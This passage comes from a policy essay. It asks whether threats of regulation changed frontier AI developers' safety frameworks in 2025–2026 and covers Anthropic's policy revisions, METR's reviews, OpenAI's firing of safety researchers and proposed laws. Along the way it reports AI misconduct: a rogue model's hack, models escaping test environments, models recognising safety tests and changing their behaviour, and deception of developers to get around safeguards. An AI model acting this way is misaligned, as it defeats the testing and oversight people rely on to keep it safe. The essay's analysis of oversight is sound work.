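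| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | The announcement of Mythos had raised concern in Washington |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from a public risk report, but can show the full version to fewer employees | Two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act |

If the threat of regulation drove these revisions, companies would have loosened their promises when the threat weakened and tightened them when it grew. The first two rows fit this pattern, as do the tightenings of September 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's largest retreat does not, because it came just after California's law took effect.

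Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it could have kept the stronger policy without making it part of that document. This weakens the explanation that the retreat happened because the law gives companies a reason to promise less, although lawyers may still have worried about public statements that the company might not honour.

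The dates of these revisions are weak evidence that the threat of regulation caused them. A company needs months to rewrite such a policy, so Anthropic must have drafted most of its October 2024 version before it knew about the veto. Because there were dozens of bills, orders and votes between 2023 and 2026, almost any revision would have fallen within a few weeks of one. All the leading developers faced the same American politics, which leaves no unthreatened company for comparison.

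Changes in the models over the same period offer a simpler explanation for some revisions. Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders on 14 May 2025. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the higher level of protection to a model for the first time. The company argued that the narrower promise reflected the actual threat, because theft by its few trusted employees added little to the risk of weapons misuse. It may also have found the original promise too hard to keep. Both explanations fit the timing better than the House vote does, because the vote came after the revision.

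### What METR found at Anthropic

Until 2026, outsiders judged these frameworks mainly from public documents. That year, Anthropic gave confidential material to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). This makes METR more independent than the accountants who once reviewed their competitors for a fee, but it still needs the company's invitation to do a review.

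METR first examined misalignment, the possibility that Anthropic's models might pursue aims the company had not intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe for several separate reasons: the models probably could not do much harm in secret, the known problems with their behaviour were mild, and monitoring would probably catch some of the problems the company had missed.

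In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

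Anthropic's conclusion held up under review, but most of its supporting argument did not. This is worrying because the remaining reason, that its models are too weak to do harm, will not last. Each new model is more capable, and a company that relies on this reason will need better safeguards once it is no longer true. The review is also a good sign for outside scrutiny, since someone who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

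METR's second project concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for this is met when the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings what would normally take two, and automation has plausibly contributed substantially to the doubling. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally brought a 9-fold gain each year, the company would have to see or expect roughly an 81-fold gain in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

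In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

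Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and a company that wants to slow the race has more reason than most to keep such details secret. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement, much as investors had to trust auditors.

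Five days later Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from its existing models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but an earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic might soon reach the threshold.

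Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for research into much stronger security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and public reports on all of these. It also requires an outside review when the company removes important material from a risk report. The promise that Anthropic gave up in February would have required it to stop unless it had safeguards that it considered adequate.

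### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR was also part of a dispute at OpenAI, which announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

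Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss the researchers without seeing what they shared and what permission they had. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including information that could help someone steal or misuse a model. But even justified dismissals could discourage other employees from sharing information with outside evaluators. An employee who isn't sure what an evaluator is allowed to see has a strong reason to share less, and the evaluator may never learn what is missing.

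A safety framework's rules for internal reporting help only if employees believe them. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets employees report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Employees judge such promises partly by what happens to people who raise concerns, including at other companies.

### Doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the models' power and people's ability to control them. Both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the companies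 could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what thousands of employees think. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company's response amounted to a denial. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

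Anthropic's last point shows a weakness in frameworks that focus on release. A company's own staff and AI agents may use an unreleased model for months, with access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models for this reason, and Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research.

Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had already postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this work would move from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier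 models until its classifiers improved, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei publicly described this as an experiment and said that no security incident had prompted the longer delay.

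These steps were a greater sacrifice for Anthropic than publishing another document would have been. Amodei pointed out that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes six weeks a substantial loss. The steps also went beyond the company's framework, since none of its three promises about competitors clearly required them.

Amodei's motives are harder to establish. The disclosure came four weeks after an election that had increased the chance of a federal law, and less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. But he had called for a slower pace in September, before either event, and Anthropic had meant to start training in November, so it probably decided on the delay before the Axios report appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also asked for legislation that would bind his competitors. He may have wanted to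 show that slowing down is possible, to influence the law Congress writes, or both.

Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has not published a test that the new security and alignment work must pass, so the company alone will decide when training can begin.

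## What the evidence predicts for AI safety frameworks

Anthropic's delay shows that a developer can slow down when no law requires it, but one company's decision is weak evidence of what its competitors will do. Other industries are a better guide because their records show which conditions helped threats of regulation change conduct. The table applies eight of those conditions to frontier AI developers in early December 2026.

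| Condition | Situation of frontier AI developers | Effect on discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the law | More law is likely in California and uncertain in Congress, but good conduct may not prevent it | Unclear |
| Outsiders' ability to see a breach | Publications are visible, while testing, security and internal use are mostly hidden | Works against |
| Number of firms | A handful, and one firm's accident could bring a law on all of them | Favours |
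| Clarity of targets | Exact for reporting deadlines, vague for acceptable risk | Works against |
| Sanctions | Small fines in American states, larger ones in the EU | Unclear |
| Foreign competition | A country's law cannot control research abroad | Works against |
| Lobbying power | Developers have money and help to draft the bills | Works against |
| Speed of the technology | Models and frameworks change faster than statutes | Works against |

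Visibility and sanctions on individual firms probably matter more than the other conditions, so simply counting conditions would be misleading. Norwegian companies and American auditors changed most once each firm had to answer for its own conduct to someone who could check it.

### Credibility, visibility and targets

The threat of stricter law grew during 2026. In July, after a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom told California's agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom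 orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

Newsom published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include baseline standards, independent testing both during training and before release, and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A day later, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act that would include civil penalties and emergency powers and would allow stricter state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

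But developers have little reason to think good conduct will make a law less likely or less strict. Newsom acted after dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and a careful developer cannot stop a competitor's model from causing the next one. Developers are therefore more likely to prepare for new rules, or lobby over the details, than to improve in the hope of avoiding them. Preparation can be valuable, as British drinks makers showed, but they knew exactly what the tax would penalise.

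Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a framework, but they can't see most of its safety work. In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers could meaningfully judge whether companies were keeping their own commitments (ARI 2026). These groups want stricter laws, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but METR's findings on Anthropic's monitoring support their claim.

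Full access would solve only part of this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear safeguards, where inspectors can count centrifuges. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The paper also cites evidence that leading models recognise safety tests with close to 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their behaviour.

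No safety target is as exact as the deadlines for reporting incidents. Even under the FRONTIER Act's test for the largest developers, two honest assessors could easily disagree, because a model's expected benefits and the risk of a rare disaster are both hard to measure.

The effect of sanctions is harder to predict. California's $1 million fine is trivial for a leading developer. The penalties the Law Society faced were also small, but its complaints handling improved under a Commissioner who could inspect its files and criticise it publicly. California has no equivalent inspector. The European Commission has stronger powers, but they are too new to judge.

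### Competitors, lobbyists and time

Having few firms does little to prevent free-riding. In the earlier example, a firm that spends 25 could expect to save 2.5 if there were ten firms and 5 if there were five, still far less than it spends. The stronger reason for optimism is that one company's accident can hurt all AI developers, just as one nuclear accident can hurt all nuclear operators. AI developers therefore have a reason to watch the weakest among them, although they have not built anything like the nuclear industry's inspections.

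Foreign competition gives developers more to lose by restraining themselves. A government can regulate foreign products sold in its territory, as the EU does, but it cannot stop a foreign laboratory from training a more capable model. Coggins and colleagues point out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, another developer could still release something dangerous. Solicitors could not make this argument about complaints handling, and nuclear operators could not easily make it about reactor safety. Developers know that legislators who accept the argument will hesitate to carry out a threat to regulate.

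The companies also help decide what the threatened law contains. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when they posed an imminent, catastrophic risk. Critics objected that this let technology companies decide how many casualties were acceptable (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). But the developers do not lobby as one group. Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposing political campaigns, so the industry may have more trouble blocking a bill than the large accounting firms had weakening the SEC's consulting rule in 2000.

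Legislation is slow by the standards of this industry. Anthropic has revised its framework at least three times since New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which has not yet taken effect. California tries to keep up by having its Department of Technology recommend changes to SB 53 every year (Governor of California (2025)), but the legislature still has to adopt them.

### Four predictions that could fail

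Together these conditions suggest that threats will mainly improve what outsiders can observe and what companies can change cheaply. Four more specific predictions follow.

Developers will keep promises more reliably when outsiders can see whether they have kept them. They will probably publish risk reports on time more reliably than they protect model weights or test models thoroughly. Public records cannot test this prediction, because a hidden breach looks like compliance. Only auditors with full access could test it, perhaps under the Illinois law from 2028. If they find that developers keep both kinds of promise equally often, the prediction is wrong.

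Commitments will loosen when the threat of regulation recedes. A good test would come if Congress or a court removed the state laws and no comparable rules replaced them. Someone who did not know the dates could then score the strength of each framework's commitments before and after the change. If the leading developers' commitments stayed equally strong for a year, that would count heavily against the prediction. Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, just after California's law took effect, which already counts against the prediction to some extent.

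Spending on safety will rise when a government announces a specific regulator that can impose penalties, as the Law Society's spending did in 2003. The useful measure is the share of a company's staff and computing power that goes to safety and security, because total spending is growing anyway. The prediction fails if this share does not rise in the year after the announcement, or if it was already rising just as fast beforehand. Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to this work before any such announcement, so researchers would need figures from well before it.

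The fourth prediction is that developers will add safety documents faster than they adopt binding limits. A binding limit is a stated condition under which a developer must stop training, using or releasing a model, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic had one until February 2026, then replaced it with conditional promises and more reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply superficially. The prediction is wrong if, by the end of 2027, more leading developers have voluntarily adopted such a limit than have added a new kind of safety report.

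The second and third predictions are better tests of the effect of threats than the other two, because a company that cared only about its reputation would keep its visible promises and publish many documents even if no legislature had threatened it.

### Where AI developers differ from earlier industries

Solicitors and auditors had professional bodies that could make rules for their members and, in principle, help to remove the worst of them. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and a company that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its products. A government that tells the AI industry to reform therefore has no single organisation to hold responsible. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models in use, notes that a self-regulatory body cannot reach companies that refuse to join or people who modify models with public weights. It rates self-regulation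 the weakest of the four arrangements it considers.

AI developers also lack a long professional tradition. Accountants could tighten their inventory checks soon after the McKesson & Robbins fraud because they already knew how to count stock. AI developers are still working out which tests and safeguards work, so even a company that wants to satisfy legislators may not know how.

Some developers ask for regulation, so the prospect of a law does not always threaten them. Anthropic backed SB 53, while OpenAI did not endorse it (Fortune, 2025). A law poses little threat to a company that already meets its requirements and wants its competitors to do the same. Such a company may still fear a stricter law, and it may write its framework partly as a model for a mild one. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of these frameworks, suggested that voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation.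 A good framework may therefore be an attempt to shape the law rather than prevent it.

Employees, customers and courts also put pressure on developers. Staff can leave or speak out, and business customers can refuse to buy a model they consider unsafe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay ordinary damages, so lawsuits can deter them from causing harm on that scale. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that harm from the worst AI failures could exceed what traditional compensation can cover. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, liability is the weakest deterrent for the disasters that frameworks mainly address. These other pressures also make it harder to tell whether the threat of regulation is responsible when conduct improves. Rost gives voluntary commitments failing marks on accountability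 and three other criteria, but accepts that the developers have invested more in safety than any law required.

The most serious difference is that a first failure of AI safety, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that its developer could not regain control of, might leave society no chance to learn from it. Enron, Three Mile Island and the phone-hacking scandal all led to reform because society survived them and could learn from them.

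The events of 2026 partly answer this worry. Models caused incidents that alarmed legislators but were not catastrophic, and within months there were new bills in Congress and recommendations in California. But no stricter federal law has followed so far, and not every danger is preceded by incidents of this kind. When a model escapes a test environment, the escape draws attention to weak containment, but legislators learn little from it about whether another model could help someone make a biological weapon.

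### Wu's case for threats and Brito's reply

Wu defended regulatory threats for technologies that change faster than statutes. When a technology or business model is new, an agency has few reliable facts. If it makes a binding rule, it may write a mistake into law for years, and court challenges can prolong the uncertainty. If it waits, companies will establish their practices and business models without any public influence. Wu therefore recommended that officials instead warn companies about conduct that concerns the agency. A warning is quick, officials can withdraw it, and a company that disagrees can refuse to comply and force the agency to take formal action.

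One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company agreed to stop and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

Brito, in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, calls Wu's choice between rules and inaction a false dilemma. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops, make emergency rules, or start making a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. Brito argues that officials who know too little to write a sensible rule also know too little to make a sensible threat. A mistaken threat can do real damage even though companies may ignore it, because officials make threats in order to change behaviour.

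Brito's deeper objection is that threats replace the rule of law with the discretion of officials. In formal rulemaking, an agency must publish its plans, consider comments and defend the result in court. An agency that uses threats skips these steps, and companies can't plan for demands that officials may invent at any time.

Brito illustrates the danger with Buckyballs, sets of small magnets sold as a desk toy for adults. Some children swallowed such magnets and needed surgery. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked the makers to stop selling them. Eleven firms agreed, but the company behind Buckyballs and one other refused. Officials contacted the company's main retailers, and several dropped the product. The commission sued the company the morning after it submitted a plan to address the problem. The company closed that December, before any court or agency had ruled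 that the magnets were illegal.

Brito admits that this is one anecdote, and the agency went beyond threats by suing and proposing a formal ban. But the case is a counterexample to Wu's claim that a company can safely refuse, because pressure on the retailers ruined the company before it could get a hearing.

Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions very well. But evidence from other industries indicates that threats work best when officials can name an exact change and check whether it has happened, which they can rarely do while the facts are unclear. Wu's argument may therefore justify threats mainly when they are least likely to work, a problem neither writer addresses.

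In AI, Brito's objection is stronger against private pressure from the White House than against public threats of legislation. A legislator who threatens to pass a bill is threatening to use the normal democratic process, though Halfteck's worry about bypassing a vote remains. But a developer that wants government contracts or favourable treatment can hardly refuse the White House. Laws such as SB 53 offer a compromise between the two positions, since they make companies report facts without setting a technical standard too early.

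### Designs for a more credible threat

A legislature could enact a reserve power over AI developers and publish the conditions for using it. This would remove doubt about whether a bill can pass, but the conditions have to be exact. The power over solicitors' complaints had no exact conditions for its use, and ministers left it unused for more than four years.

The current proposals have a similar weakness. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) defines as one that is present or impending. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the size of the disaster but not the evidence that would justify acting before it happened. Bureau of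 AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the same criticism of the SAFE AI Act and of California's recommendations, and adds that a shutdown order is useless if nobody has tested how to carry it out.

A better trigger would be an event that has already happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four parts of the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident require no harm. Those three cover stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards. A legislature could make any such incident automatically trigger an outside inspection, and have a second one suspend work on the model until the inspectors are satisfied. Officials would keep their discretion for emergencies, while developers would know in advance the consequences of a lesser failure.

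Automatic triggers give a company a reason to hide an incident if it expects a penalty for reporting it. An updated version of the FRONTIER Act would reportedly add civil penalties for near misses, which could make this worse if they punish the near miss itself rather than the failure to report it. A reserve power therefore depends on people who can find out what a company has not reported.

Independent auditors could do part of this work. In September 2026 California adopted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent AI audits (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors under conflict-of-interest rules and have Congress's audit office report every year on whether they remain independent of the industry. The updated version would also guarantee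 the assessors access inside the companies.

The auditor's access matters more than the licence, since an auditor who sees only what the developer selects could repeat the mistakes of peer review. An auditor whom the developer can replace after a bad report could repeat them too. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers, much as the law now funds the inspection of American auditors.

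Auditors can still miss information they don't know to ask for, and employees often know what is missing. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers points to a gap in such laws. They could close it by naming the evaluators to whom employees may lawfully give confidential safety information and setting rules for protecting that information. Employees would then know whether they had a duty to speak with an evaluator or could be dismissed for it.
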